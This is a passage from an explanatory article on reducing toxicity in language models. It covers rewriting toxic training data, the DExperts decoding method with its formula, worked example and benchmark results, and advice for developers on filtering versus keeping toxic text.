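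Rewriting can also remove rude words but leave the prejudice. One published rewrite still describes a bookseller's unease whenever a Black man comes into the shop. Maini and colleagues try to avoid this by adding context. For example, they turned a web page listing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Generative Data Refinement* that rewriting a whole pretraining corpus can take up to about a third of the computation of a full training run on the same data, although a developer can reuse the rewritten text.

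### Subtracting a toxic model

Toxic text can also be useful without entering the main model's training at all. DExperts, a method that Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, introduced, uses it to train a separate "anti-expert". An "expert" learns from harmless text of the same kind. If $z_v$, $z_v^+$ and $z_v^-$ are the logits that the main model, the expert and the anti-expert give to token $v$, the new probability is

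$$\tilde{P}(v) = \frac{e^{z_v + \alpha (z_v^+ - z_v^-)}}{\sum_u e^{z_u + \alpha (z_u^+ - z_u^-)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The same rule in terms of probabilities is

$$\tilde{P}(v) \propto P(v) \left(\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the main model gives a neutral word a probability of 0.40 and an insult 0.05. The expert and anti-expert give the neutral word the same probability, but the expert gives the insult 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.20. With $\alpha = 2$, the insult's weight shrinks by a factor of 100, so it falls from 1/8 as probable as the neutral word to 1/800. A word that is common in both toxic and harmless comments keeps its weight because the expert and anti-expert probabilities cancel out.

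Liu and colleagues trained both extra models on reader comments. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had called toxic. They tested the method on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts, generating 25 continuations of each. Perplexity here measures how unlikely the output is under a larger GPT-2 model, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

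| Method | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.45 |
| Continued pretraining on clean web pages | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.21 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless comments (the expert alone) | 0.464 | 0.485 | 40.61 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small extra models | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.20 |
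| DExperts, large extra models | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.41 |

DExperts reduced toxicity much more than continued pretraining on clean text did, with a similar loss of fluency. The anti-expert accounted for most of the reduction, and adding an expert made the output more fluent. Human raters also judged the output less toxic than GPT-2's and equally fluent.

Liu and colleagues still reduced toxicity substantially when they trained the anti-expert on only about 650 toxic comments, which took about three minutes on one GPU.

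Later tests found weaknesses in DExperts. Comparing published results for models with 1.3 billion parameters, Prabhumoye and colleagues report that it cut toxicity probability by 69.5% but lowered accuracy on standard language tasks by 15%. When Shao and colleagues tested it on ToxiGen, it reduced the toxicity probability of the largest GPT-2 only from 0.54 to 0.48, though that of Falcon-7B fell from 0.59 to 0.29. DExperts also requires running two extra models for every token, which adds about a third to the number of parameters in use when both are GPT-2 Small and the main model is GPT-2 Large.

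Liu and colleagues first selected the main model's nucleus with $p = 0.9$ and then applied the correction to the tokens in it. For greedy decoding, a developer would have to apply the correction before choosing a token, since it can't change anything once only one token is left.

### Which approach suits which developer?

Filtering out toxic text is the safer choice for a developer who publishes a base model's weights, even though it makes the model worse at recognizing toxicity and removes some text about minority groups. The developer can't make users apply steering, labels or an anti-expert, and without them the 4chan model scored about 15 points higher for toxicity than the clean one. An alternative is to train on toxic text with a masked or unlikelihood loss, which requires nothing from users.

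Filtering the training data affects how a model behaves at first, but a user can still change that behavior later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that filtered text related to biological threats, suggests that filtering gives lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity. Gehman and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 showed that toxic wording is easy to teach a model.

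A company that offers a model only as a service has a better case for keeping some toxic text in pretraining, because it can ensure that preference training takes place, steering stays on and every prompt carries the right label. Evidence for deliberately adding toxic text comes mainly from one small model, so the company should pretrain small test models with different shares of toxic text and compare them after all the later steps. If customers can fine-tune the model, the company should repeat the comparison after a round of harmless fine-tuning.

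Someone who fine-tunes an existing small model has little reason to leave toxic examples in the data. The 4chan experiment added toxic text during pretraining, so it does not show that adding it during fine-tuning makes toxicity easier to control. The existing model has probably seen plenty of toxic text already.

If some toxic examples contain information that the model needs, the developer can rewrite them and have a person check each rewrite. If the task is to recognise abuse, the developer can put the toxic comment in the prompt, where the usual mask excludes it from the training loss, and the correct label in the response.

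The developer could use the removed examples to help train an anti-expert if a small model with the same vocabulary is available. A small fine-tuning set may contain far fewer than the 650 toxic comments that Liu and colleagues used, but public collections such as Civil Comments could supply the rest.
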